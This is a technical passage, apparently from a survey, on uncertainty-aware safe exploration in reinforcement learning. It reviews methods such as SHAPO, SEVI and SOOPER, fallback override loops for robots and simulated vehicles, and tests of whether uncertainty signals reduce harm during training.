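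A designer can also reward uncertainty during training and treat it as a warning afterwards. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) does this for an agent that controls a simulated power grid. The agent has several networks that each predict a distribution of future return, and its epistemic score is the average squared distance of these distributions from their common centre. During training, the agent adds a weighted epistemic score to each action's expected return as a bonus and picks the action with the highest total. The target share of the bonus falls as training goes on. After training, control passes to a conventional optimiser when the score is high.

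Zhang divided the grid's operating conditions into coarse regions and counted how many the agent reached. With the uncertainty bonus, the agent reached more regions than it did with fixed random noise, and a higher share of them were free of voltage and overload violations. The candidate actions may partly explain this, since they included only permitted device settings and small changes to the policy's own choice. Zhang counted each region only once, so the count doesn't give the total number of violations during training. A bonus weight of 0.3 worked best. With smaller weights the agent explored too little, and with larger ones it kept trying uncertain actions for too long.

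### Separate models for reward and harm

Zhang's networks predict a single quantity, reward minus a multiple of the constraint cost. A bonus for uncertainty about this quantity encourages the agent to explore where harm is uncertain just as much as where reward is uncertain. Using separate models for reward and cost avoids this, because the agent can then be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

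Two routes might have the same expected reward of 5, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. On route A, the models' reward predictions differ, but all the models predict that a collision is unlikely. On route B, their reward predictions are similar, but one model in ten predicts a certain collision and the other nine predict none.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, mean and standard deviation | 5 and 2 | 5 and 0.5 |
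| Collision probability, mean and standard deviation | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Combined value, mean and standard deviation | 4.9 and 2.0 | 4.0 and 3.0 |
| Combined mean plus one standard deviation | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Reward plus one deviation, minus 10 × (collision probability plus one deviation) | 6.8 | 1.5 |

With the combined score, the agent takes route B because of the disagreement about whether it will crash there. (The combined standard deviation assumes that errors about reward and harm are independent.) With separate models, the agent takes route A and learns about the reward there. Kahn and colleagues already use half of this design in their robots, which have a learned model of collisions and a known task cost. They suggest combining their method with optimistic but still cautious exploration.

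Using two models eases the conflict but doesn't remove it, because sometimes the agent needs to learn about the harm itself. In Young's coin-flip construction, the agent can only find out whether the tyres grip by driving in the wet, and with a pessimistic model of harm it would never do so. Because the collision cost grows with the square of speed, the agent can still learn if a gentle version of the experiment exists. At a cautious risk of 50% and with $c = 10$, the expected collision cost is 7.2 at 1.2 metres per second but only 0.2 at 0.2 metres per second. The robot can therefore approach slowly and add the result to its data, even if it bumps into something. On a motorway or at the edge of a cliff there may be no gentle version, and the agent then has to get the missing information from a simulator or a human driver.

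### A policy update that starts from a worse policy

SHAPO (sharpness-aware policy optimization), the method of Mani and colleagues, builds caution into the policy update. A policy is sharp if its performance drops steeply after a small change to its weights. SHAPO does not compute a collision probability or require an ensemble of policies.

The starting point is an ordinary algorithm that maximises reward minus a multiple of safety cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to improve this objective fastest. It limits the size of each step with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. For a small change $\epsilon$, the quantity $\tfrac12\epsilon^{T}F\epsilon$ approximates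 the KL divergence between the old and new policies. SHAPO then adds a detour:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Find the change $\epsilon$ that lowers the objective the most while keeping the KL divergence within a limit $\delta$:
$$\epsilon = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{T}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$
3. Compute a new gradient $\tilde g$ at the worse policy, $\theta + \epsilon$.
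4. Go back to $\theta$ and take the ordinary limited step, but in the direction given by $\tilde g$.

The agent never acts with the worse policy. It reuses the batch it already has to estimate what that policy's gradient would be.

Weighting by $F$ makes the limit apply to behaviour rather than to raw weight values. Weights differ greatly in how much they affect the actions, so two policies whose weights are equally far from $\theta$ can behave very differently.

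Mani and colleagues interpret the detour as pessimism about epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the weights are uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on $\theta$ and covariance $F^{-1}/n$, where $n$ is the number of independent samples behind the estimate. To a first approximation, the objective then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{g^{T}F^{-1}g/n}$. The change in step 2 lowers the objective by $\sqrt{2\delta\, g^{T}F^{-1}g}$. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations that marks a chosen percentile, the two match when

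$$\delta = \frac{z^2}{2n}$$

The worse policy is then the most probable policy with performance at or below that percentile. For the 5th percentile, $z$ is −1.645, so with 10,000 independent samples $\delta$ would be about 0.00014.

### What the detour does to a rare action

A simplified case shows the effect on one action. Let the policy draw its actions from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let $A$ be the advantage of an action $a$, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the policy's average. The ordinary gradient has size $|A|\,\|a\|$. With $\rho = \sqrt{2\delta}$, the SHAPO gradient has size

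$$|A|\, d\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\|a\|^2 - d^2}{2}\right)$$

where $d = \|a\| - \rho$ for a bad action and $d = \|a\| + \rho$ for a good one.

An action of size 3 is rare under this policy. With $\rho = 0.1$, if the action is bad, $d = 2.9$ and the exponential is 1.34, so the multiplier is $2.9 \times 1.34 = 3.9$ instead of 3, about 30% larger. If it is good, $d = 3.1$ and the exponential is 0.74, so the multiplier is 2.3, about 24% smaller. For an action of size 1, which is common, the gradient shrinks by about 1% in both cases. A crash after a sharp swerve therefore changes the policy more than it would without the adjustment, and a good outcome after a sharp swerve changes it less.

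"Bad" here means a negative advantage, and the advantage mixes reward with safety cost. A harmless action that wastes time therefore gets the same extra weight as one that hits a pedestrian if their advantages are equal. SHAPO versions of two other algorithms, CPO and CRPO, reduce this problem by computing separate gradients for reward and cost.

The example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its strength. A $\rho$ of 0.1 corresponds to $\delta = 0.005$, but Mani and colleagues most often got the best results with $\delta = 0.0001$, which gives $\rho = 0.014$ in the same formula and changes the gradient by only about 4% either way. A real network may behave differently, because $\delta$ limits the average change over all states, and the change in a few of them can be much larger. A real update also uses one perturbation for the whole batch, whereas the example computes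 a separate one for each action.

### Results from simulated control tasks

Mani and colleagues measured safety during training, so their results bear directly on exploration, but they tested only in simulation. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a robot moves to a target or presses buttons while avoiding hazards, with a permitted cost of 10. In Ant and Walker2d, a body must run without falling, and every fall is a violation. Training lasted 10 million steps on the first pair of tasks and 5 million on the second, with five repetitions. The team added SHAPO to four existing algorithms, CPO, PIDLag, CRPO and SauteRL. They left SauteRL out of the running tasks because it tracks the remaining cost budget, which is zero from the start in those tasks.

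SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every comparison. On PointGoal1, SauteRL already had the lowest rate of safety cost, and SHAPO lowered it further without reducing the return. It also reduced the cost of the worst episodes. For Ant, the 95th percentile of episode cost dropped. For Walker2d, that percentile stayed near one fall per episode, but the 80th percentile dropped.

The comparison somewhat favours SHAPO, because Mani and colleagues tuned its two extra settings but left the original algorithms at their published settings. They tried $\delta$ between 0.00001 and 0.001. Too small a value had no effect, and too large a value made training unstable. On a real robot, this search would involve full training runs at bad settings, and the robot would fall during those runs.

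In ablations that changed or removed one part of SHAPO at a time, limiting the perturbation by raw weight distance worked less well than using $F$. SHAPO also perturbs the critic, the network that estimates value. Perturbing only the critic improved the return but could raise the safety cost. Perturbing only the policy clearly reduced the safety cost, and perturbing both worked best. The extra computation raised training time modestly, from 85 to 100 minutes on PointGoal1.

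Mani and colleagues also tried SHAPO on ordinary tasks with no safety cost. It helped on Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, but helped little on HalfCheetah, which has no comparable failure. These results support the idea that SHAPO works by making the policy learn more from rare disasters. They are weaker evidence on whether the method responds to missing data.

### Is it really epistemic caution?

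The epistemic interpretation depends on $n$, the number of independent samples, which nobody knows because successive steps of a run are correlated. Mani and colleagues accept this and treat $\delta$ as a number to tune. But a fixed $\delta$ then implies a percentile that changes throughout training. If every step counted as an independent sample, $\delta = 0.0001$ would give:

| Steps so far | Implied percentile |
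|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33rd |
| 10,000 | 8th |
| 100,000 | 0.0004th |

Correlated steps would slow the fall but not reverse it. SHAPO with a fixed $\delta$ is therefore least pessimistic at the beginning, when the agent has the least data, and becomes more pessimistic as it learns. Epistemic uncertainty should instead start high and fall as the agent learns. Mani and colleagues defend SHAPO's pattern by arguing that early pessimism would suppress exploration and later pessimism guards against remaining errors. That may be good engineering, but it fits badly with their argument that the danger is greatest in early training.

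They also tested the theoretically recommended schedule, which fixes the percentile and shrinks $\delta$ as steps accumulate. It beat the original algorithm too. The 1st and 40th percentiles both gave good results, even though their $\delta$ values differ by a factor of more than 80. If the percentile controlled how cautious the agent was about missing data, changing it this much should have affected the results more.

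A more basic limit is that both $g$ and $F$ come from states that the current policy has visited. In the wet-bend example, the steering model's feature for road reflections is always zero on dry roads, so dry drives produce no gradient for that feature's weight. The perturbation therefore leaves the weight unchanged, however uncertain it is, and SHAPO can't add pessimism about wet roads until the car has driven on one.

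A more modest interpretation fits the results better. SHAPO favours policies that still behave well after a small change to their weights, and every training update is such a change. An agent that moves along the edge of a hazard may score well now but enter it after the next update, so keeping the agent farther from the edge prevents violations whether or not data near the edge are scarce.

SHAPO also produces no uncertainty estimate for an individual image. Its caution is stored in the policy's weights, and when the camera shows the first wet bend, the method gives the car no signal to slow down, look for another route or reject the steering angle it has just chosen.

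## Replacing uncertain actions with a fallback policy

Unlike SHAPO, an override loop can reject a single steering angle. A learned model checks each action before the car carries it out. If the action looks dangerous, or the check itself seems unreliable, a more cautious controller, called a fallback policy or recovery policy, supplies a replacement action. On the private road, the safety driver both decided when to step in and supplied the replacement action.

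### The override loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The learning policy proposes an action for the current observation.
2. A model estimates the action's risk and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. If both numbers are low enough, the car carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses one.
4. The software stores the observation, the action the car actually took and the result. The learning policy later trains on these records.

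On the first wet bend, the policy might propose an 8° turn without slowing. The model estimates the risk at 2%, but its uncertainty is high because it has no data on wet roads. The fallback policy therefore takes over and slows the car, and the software stores that action and its outcome, not the proposed 8° turn.

Replacing uncertain actions requires an algorithm that can learn from actions its policy didn't choose. PPO learns only from the current policy's actions, so it would need a correction for every step where the fallback took over.

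### What the learner loses

Overrides hide the outcomes of rejected actions, which affects learning as well as calibration, because the policy may keep proposing those actions. Suppose the policy values the 8° turn at 10 and a slower 5° turn at 6. The loop rejects the 8° turn every time and brakes, which turns out to be worth 3. The new records include the result of braking, but nothing in them lowers the estimate of 10 for the 8° turn, so the policy proposes it again on the next lap.

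One remedy is to score a proposed action by the reward the fallback earns after taking over. If the software records that proposing the 8° turn led to a takeover worth 3, the estimate falls from 10 to 3 and the policy switches to the 5° turn. Wendl and colleagues do this in SOOPER, where the agent practises in a learned model of its surroundings. A practice run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a deliberately low estimate of the reward the fallback would then earn. The agent needed the fallback less and less as training went on. When the researchers removed the early endings, it continued to incur high costs on a simulated pole-swinging task and a simulated race car.

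Another remedy is to have the learner imitate the replacement. Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Some Supervision Required*, describe an agent that can consult an existing policy. Let $Q$ be the estimated value of an action and $E$ the uncertainty of that estimate. The agent compares its own action $a$ with the existing policy's action $\bar a$:

$$k = \frac{\big[Q(s,\bar a)+E(s,\bar a)\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+E(s,a)\big]}{Q(s,a)}$$

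If $k$ is at least a chosen constant, usually 1, the agent takes the existing policy's action and trains itself to copy it. On a simulated four-legged robot, an existing policy that could mostly walk helped the agent learn to walk with about 15% of the experience it otherwise needed. An existing policy stuck in a poor solution slowed learning slightly.

This rule treats uncertainty as a bonus, even though it looks like a safety override. Suppose the agent's own action has $Q = 10$ and $E = 1$, and the existing policy's action has $Q = 9$ and $E = 14$. Then $k = (23 - 11)/10 = 1.2$, and the agent takes the existing policy's action largely because its result is unknown. That is reasonable for Tai and colleagues, who wanted faster learning and did not measure safety. The rule would work as a safety rule only if someone had separately shown that the existing policy was safe.

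### What the fallback has to do

A fallback policy takes over when things are already going wrong, so it has to work from difficult starting states. It also has to act in time and leave the learner in a state from which it can continue. Braking may meet these requirements on an empty road, but stopping is much less adequate for a robot arm that has jammed a connector against a circuit board, because the stopped arm may still be pressing on the board.

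Learning the fallback policy by trial and error would risk the failures it is meant to prevent, because the robot would have to practice close to failure. Shithil and Liu therefore trained a recovery policy before exploration began, using demonstrations in which human operators steered the robot by remote control from near-failure positions back to safer ones. They recorded 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the real robot.

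A fallback that can do part of the task may also help the agent learn. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target a robot had to reach. With a fallback that only braked, the agent stayed within its cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback had already learned to reach the larger target. The two agents also used different switching rules, so the fallback may not explain all of the difference in learning speed.

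If the loop overrides an action because the state is unfamiliar, the state may also be unfamiliar to a learned fallback. Shithil and Liu train their recovery policy to minimise the risk their model predicts, so the model's errors can carry over to the policy. A simple rule such as "brake in a straight line" at least doesn't depend on training data.

### Trucks on motorways and cars at junctions

Two simulation studies from 2020 tested policies that had finished training, using disagreement about action values to trigger a fallback. The first, the truck study by Hoel and colleagues, measured the uncertainty of each action by dividing the spread of the ensemble's value estimates by their mean. At each step, the truck considered ten possible actions and chose the one with the highest average value among those whose ratio was below 0.02. If there were none, it stayed in its lane and braked at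 4 metres per second squared.

The threshold was based on the ratio's values during training, which settled at about 0.01 for the chosen action. The ratio exceeded 0.2 when the truck met an oncoming vehicle, which it had never encountered on its one-way training road. In test episodes with traffic like that in training, the ensemble learned to avoid all collisions without the check, so adding the check could not reduce collisions there.

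In one unfamiliar scene, a stationary vehicle blocked the lane 300 metres ahead of the truck, which was travelling at 25 metres per second. The truck's sensors reached 200 metres, but its gentle braking option, which slowed it at 1 metre per second squared, needed about 312 metres to stop it. Without the uncertainty check, the ensemble would have kept the truck at the same speed and crashed. The check prevented this because the ensemble's uncertainty rose above the threshold as soon as the obstacle came into range, which triggered the fallback while it still had the roughly 78 metres it needed to stop the truck.

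The check also worked without the fallback. In another scene, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, and the truck's highest-valued actions were lane changes into the car's path. Their ratio was above 0.025, compared with about 0.015 for braking gently in lane. The truck therefore braked gently, waited for the car to pass and then overtook. But these are chosen examples and don't provide a collision rate.

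In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the same method to a car crossing one or two streams of traffic. The car could go first, give way or follow one of up to four other vehicles. They set the uncertainty threshold at 0.2, slightly above the 99th percentile of 0.15 in test episodes. The fallback was a harder version of giving way.

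| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic at the speeds used in training, 8–12 metres per second | Occasional collisions | None in the test episodes |
| Traffic at up to 20 metres per second | More collisions | Most of them avoided, with more use of the fallback |

The first row is useful because the check caught mistakes in conditions that the car had trained for. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some situations were so rare in training that the networks had not learned to cancel their random priors there. The test set had 100 episodes, so by the $3/n$ rule, zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

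Part of this success may come from detecting risk as well as unfamiliarity. Reaching the goal earned 1 and a collision earned −1. If we ignore the smaller terms, a 5% chance of collision gives a mean value of 0.9, and the threshold of 0.2 allows a standard deviation of up to 0.18. At a 40% chance of collision, the mean is 0.2 and the limit falls to 0.04. The check is therefore much stricter when a collision is more likely, even if the networks disagree no more than before.

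The fallback could also brake harder than a real car. Its maximum deceleration was 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than the acceleration of gravity, which is enough to stop a car travelling at 10 metres per second in 5 metres. With the tyre grip assumed earlier, the same stop would take about 7 metres on a dry road and 13 on a wet one.

The check stayed off during training because the uncertainty was still changing. At the start, untrained networks with random priors would probably disagree about every action, so the truck would brake constantly and learn little else. Using overrides during exploration requires some initial competence, whether from recorded demonstrations, a simulator or a fallback that already does part of the task.

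### A safety critic with two thresholds

SEVI, the system of Shithil and Liu, uses an override loop while a robot learns. Its risk model is a safety critic, a network that predicts the probability of a future safety violation after a given action. If $c_t$ is 1 for a violation at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to predict

$$y_t = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $\hat Q$ is its own risk estimate for the next step and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps therefore has a predicted risk of $0.99^k$, and the factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the calculation once a violation has happened.

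The critic's evidential output also supplies a variance, which Shithil and Liu use as the epistemic uncertainty. The fallback takes over if

$$\text{risk} \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{uncertainty} \ge \tau_{\text{epi}}$$

To be cautious, SEVI runs two critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates. Before exploration, Shithil and Liu tried many pairs of thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed runs and kept the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones. For the real robot, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. At ten actions a second, an accurate critic's risk estimate would reach 0.65 about four seconds before an unavoidable violation. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9% on every task, but they don't report the effect on unsafe events.

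There were three tasks:

- In simulation, a robot pulled the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.
- Also in simulation, a robot carried a square nut to a peg. Dropping the nut, jamming it or taking it out of reach counted as unsafe.
- A real Franka arm inserted a USB connector into a slot on a motherboard. Entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard counted as unsafe.

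Each method had five training runs per simulated task and three 3-hour sessions on the real robot. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, with the finished policy's success rate in brackets.

| Method | Block stack | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override (SERL) | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| Penalty for violations, no override | 281 (71%) | 410 (55%) | 37 (70%) |
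| Ordinary safety critic with fallback | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty thresholds | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

Adding the uncertainty threshold cut unsafe events by 34%, 14% and 53% respectively. The new critic did not cause the reduction, because with only a risk threshold it did about as well as an ordinary safety critic. The recovery policy can't explain the difference either, because all the methods with a fallback used the same one.

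Uncertainty was less useful by itself. Across the three tasks, the combined thresholds led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than an uncertainty threshold alone. The table lists 479 unsafe events with the combined thresholds, which implies about 695 with uncertainty alone, compared with 626 with risk alone. This fits the objection that familiar situations can be dangerous too. The strongest evidence here supports using uncertainty as a safety signal in addition to a risk estimate.

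With the risk threshold fixed, a second threshold can only add reasons to intervene, so some of the benefit may come from intervening more often. A stricter comparison would lower the risk-only version's threshold until both versions intervened equally often. However, the higher success rates suggest that the extra interventions were well chosen, since indiscriminate ones would probably have slowed learning.

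On the real robot, the average fell from 32 events to 15, with standard deviations of 5 and 4 across sessions. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with three sessions per method. But every session used the same demonstrations, recovery policy and thresholds, so the small spread doesn't show how well SEVI would work if another team collected the data and set it up again. The result held for two kinds of recovery, backing away from an unwanted contact and escaping from a stuck position.

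Fifteen events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations. SEVI also needs failures before exploration begins, because the critic learns from failed runs and setting the thresholds takes 50 more. The uncertainty threshold prevented about 17 events per session, or 51 over three sessions, roughly as many as the failures used to set the thresholds. A team might be able to stage those failures gently, but it could not collect 50 crashes on a public road before starting exploration.

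### SEVI in changed conditions

Shithil and Liu also tested the critic separately, under conditions similar to training and under changed conditions. For the changed conditions, they moved the cameras and the block stack, shifted the nut and peg, and put new objects and cables around the USB slot.

| Task | Failures caught, normal | Failures caught, changed | Successful runs passed, normal | Successful runs passed, changed |
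|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stack | 92% | 73% | 94% | 88% |
| Nut | 66% | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| USB connector | 82% | 57% | 86% | 91% |

On all three tasks, the critic detected fewer failures in the changed conditions, where an uncertainty signal should be most useful. It did worst with the nut, missing slightly more than half the failures. SEVI still had the highest average of the two rates among the methods tested. With the shifted nut, an ensemble of five critics detected only 34% of failures. Dropout detected 55%, but it also flagged 46% of the successful runs.

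In the USB experiment, the team measured how far the critic's internal features were from their normal values, using a distance that allows for the usual spread. This distance averaged about 1.2 in normal conditions and was above 8.5 in the changed ones. Despite this clear difference, the critic missed more failures in the changed conditions and flagged fewer successful runs. A separate check on the distance might have caught some of the missed failures, although it would also have flagged harmless changes. The counts of unsafe events during training came from normal conditions, so they don't show how well the override would protect a robot exploring somewhere unfamiliar.

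In one controlled test, the evidential uncertainty estimate fell as training data increased, as it should. The team trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failed runs from one region where the USB connector gets stuck, and measured the uncertainty there. The test is valuable because the formula alone doesn't ensure this result, but it didn't test whether uncertainty stays high in places with no data. Tai and colleagues argue that evidential regression doesn't extend to the shifting data of reinforcement learning. SEVI avoids part of this problem by training its critic before exploration starts, but the critic's predictions can then go out of date as the learning policy changes.

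### Good ranking with bad calibration

The USB tests also show why it matters to measure discrimination and calibration separately. The table gives the expected calibration error and the area under the curve (AUC) for ranking.

| Method | AUC, normal | Calibration error, normal | AUC, changed | Calibration error, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ten runs | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
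| SEVI | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

In normal conditions, the ensemble ranked cases nearly as well as SEVI, but its confidence estimates were off by 38 percentage points on average. In changed conditions, dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble, even though it ranked cases much worse.

An override loop can use the ensemble's score with a threshold set on held-out runs, since this only requires the score to rank cases well. Treating the score as a probability, for instance in the formula that weighs a crash against a needless stop, would give badly wrong thresholds unless the score was recalibrated first.

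Speed is a weak reason to prefer SEVI on these tasks. Its critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real robot and the ensemble took 8.2, but the robot had 100 milliseconds between actions.

### Keeping enough budget for a way out

SEVI treats risk and uncertainty as separate reasons to intervene. SOOPER adds them together and compares the total with a budget $d$ for the expected cost of an episode. Its cautious starting policy, called the prior policy, comes from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER estimates what would happen if the agent took that action and then handed over to the prior policy for the rest of the episode:

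$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the safety cost, and $\sigma_n$ is the learned model's uncertainty about the next state after $n$ episodes. The multiplier $\lambda$ turns that uncertainty into extra cost. If $C_t$ is the cost so far, the agent goes ahead only when

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

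Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10, the car has used 4, and we expect the prior policy to use another 3 after the proposed action. If uncertainty adds 1 on a dry bend, the total is 8 and the learner drives. If it adds 5 on a wet bend, the total is 12 and the prior policy takes over.

This rule leads to a safety theorem. An action that passes the test leaves enough budget for the prior policy to take over. At the next step, either another action passes the test or the prior policy takes over and uses that budget. If the first action fails, the prior policy is in control from the start, and it is assumed to meet the budget. The proof also assumes that once the prior policy takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends. SEVI, by contrast, returns control to the learner as soon as the learner's proposals pass both thresholds.

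Wendl and colleagues need five conditions for their guarantee on the expected discounted cost, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it could fail for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Each step has an independent, bell-shaped disturbance with the same variance | A gust of wind affects many steps in a row |
| Smoothness | A small change in state or action changes the next state, reward and cost by at most a known multiple | The cost may jump at the moment of a collision |
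| Limited complexity | The true dynamics belong to a specified class of functions, with a known bound on their complexity | Nobody knows the bound for tyres on a wet road |
| Safe prior policy | It meets the budget in every initially plausible model, and its future cost is no higher than the best permitted policy's from any state | The prior policy has never driven on a wet road |
| Calibrated confidence sets | The true dynamics lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the model's prediction for every state and action, in every episode | The networks agree on the same wrong prediction |

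According to the paper, the noise condition can be relaxed. The prior policy condition is much harder to meet, because the learner may hand over control in a state that the prior policy would never have reached on its own.

The theorem limits expected cost, so it allows rare episodes with serious harm. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, roughly one episode in ten could end in an early crash. Discounting weakens the limit further for later harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 100 steps into an episode adds only about 0.37 to the discounted cost.

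### When the confidence sets are too narrow

If the confidence sets exclude the true dynamics, the theorem no longer applies and the agent's cost has no guaranteed limit, though it may still be low. In the wet-bend example, suppose the networks all predict normal grip. The uncertainty then adds 1 instead of 5, so the total is 8 and the learner keeps driving, although a correct upper estimate would have been 12.

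Collecting more data may not repair the mistake. In the formal definition, the plausible models after episode $n$ are those that lie inside every confidence set so far. If one set is too narrow and excludes the true model, that model stays excluded even if later sets are wider. The practical version doesn't have this exact problem because it retrains an ensemble, but it has a related one. SOOPER rewards uncertainty when it trains in its learned model, so that the agent will collect data where the model is most uncertain. Where the networks wrongly agree, the agent gets no extra reward for checking and no extra penalty for going fast.

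Sets that are too wide cause a milder problem, since the prior policy takes over too often and learning slows. The theorem pushes hard in this direction. Its multiplier is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $m$ is the number of variables in the state, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost and a constant of the model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 4$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and both $\bar C$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, $\lambda$ is 2,970. A model uncertainty of 0.01, a tenth of the noise, would then add about 30 to the estimated cost in a single step, three times the budget in the example.

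Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on the simulated pole-swinging task. Higher values kept the cost reliably within its limit but reduced performance. This is the most direct evidence that the uncertainty term contributes to SOOPER's safety, though it covers only one task.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

In practice, an ensemble of neural networks learns the dynamics, cost and reward, and the spread of its predictions serves as $\sigma_n$. The prior policies were first trained in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment. On five simulated tasks, each repeated five times, SOOPER's average cost stayed within its limit throughout training. It performed at least as well as the other methods that met the limit. It also met the limit on a task with 64-by-64-pixel camera images, and when random disturbances of up to 0.25 were added to actions on a scale from −1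 to 1, although such noise falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. When the test was repeated with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of real driving, the car again improved while meeting the limit.

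The race car results are good evidence that an override loop can permit useful exploration on real hardware. They can't confirm the guarantee, because the neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions and the reported costs are averages. They also don't show how much of the safety came from the uncertainty estimate and how much from the cautious prior policy.

### Filters that imagine what happens next

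A latent safety filter is another form of override. It uses a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions in a compressed description of the scene instead of in full camera images. If the model predicts that an action will lead to a failure, the filter rejects the action. An ordinary latent safety filter can miss a danger if its world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome. To address this, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) account for the model's uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

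Shithil and Liu consider this approach promising but object that it depends on accurate predictions many steps ahead and on enough data about dangerous contact. They argue that a world model trained on few unsafe examples can underestimate risk in unfamiliar places and allow unsafe actions. Their own critic predicts risk directly, so errors do not build up from step to step, but it also needs examples of failure. They did not use a latent safety filter as a baseline, so it is unclear which method would protect a learning robot better.

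Imagining the future does allow the fallback to take over earlier. SEVI's critic learns from the predicted risk at the next step but not from the uncertainty of that prediction. Its uncertainty can therefore stay low on a familiar dry road just before the wet bend, and the fallback may take over only once the car is on the bend, where hard braking could cause a skid. SOOPER adds up uncertainty along the whole imagined route, so it can hand over while there is still dry road left for braking. The learner may continue if the prior policy could still stop before the bend. Once the next action would commit the car to the wet road, the uncertainty there counts against that action.

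## Testing whether the signal makes training safer

Before a car with one of these safeguards starts to explore, whoever approves the training run needs evidence for four separate claims, because one can hold while another fails. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that accurate predictions from a learned world model don't establish safety, because errors can still enter through planning, control or a later update.

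| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate falls as relevant data accumulate | Train on growing datasets and score the same held-out states each time | Uncertainty about wet bends falls after more dry driving, or stays high after wet driving |
| The score rises before violations | Record the score without acting on it, and compare unsafe runs with safe ones | Scores are as high at the same point in safe runs |
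| The intervention prevents violations | Restart a simulator from each alarm, with and without the intervention | About as many crashes either way |
| Total harm over training falls | Train with and without the signal until the policies are equally good | Fewer crashes per hour, but as many in total |

Only the last test measures the harm done during training, but it is also the most expensive. The other three can rule out a bad signal before a real car crashes.

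### Does the estimate fall with relevant data?

Suppose engineers hold out 200 images of dry bends and 200 of wet bends. They train the network on 1,000 dry images, then on 10,000 and 100,000, and measure its uncertainty on the same 400 held-out images each time. The uncertainty should fall on the dry bends but stay high on the wet ones until the engineers add wet images to the training data.

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, checked part of this on agents that were still learning. They added four uncertainty methods to an agent that learns action values and trained it on three simulated control tasks. Uncertainty from an evidential network fell during training, while uncertainty from dropout, a plain ensemble and a Gaussian-process method rose or didn't settle. Unlike SEVI's, this evidential network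 derived its evidence count from how densely the training data covered similar states.

This result is a reason for caution about dropout and plain ensembles, but uncertainty measured during training reflects several changes at once. An improving agent reaches new states, where uncertainty should be high. Its value estimates also tend to grow as it earns more reward, which can widen the gaps between the networks' estimates even if those gaps shrink relative to the size of the estimates. Measuring uncertainty on a fixed set of states removes the first problem, and dividing it by the size of the value estimates reduces the second.

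The test should start with as little data as the agent will have at first. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) describes an ensemble of ten image classifiers whose uncertainty rose with more training data up to about a thousand images, then fell. With little data, the ensemble was also about as uncertain when it classified images correctly as when it got them wrong. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that uncertainty did not fall steadily in other leading methods either, and that a modified ensemble corrected this. Both studies used fixed classifiers, and it is unknown whether networks that predict steering angles or values show the same effect. If they do, the uncertainty signal would be least reliable early in exploration.

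### Does the score rise before violations?

A crash usually ends an episode, so the moments before a crash tend to come late in the episode. A score that drifts upward during every episode will therefore seem to predict crashes.

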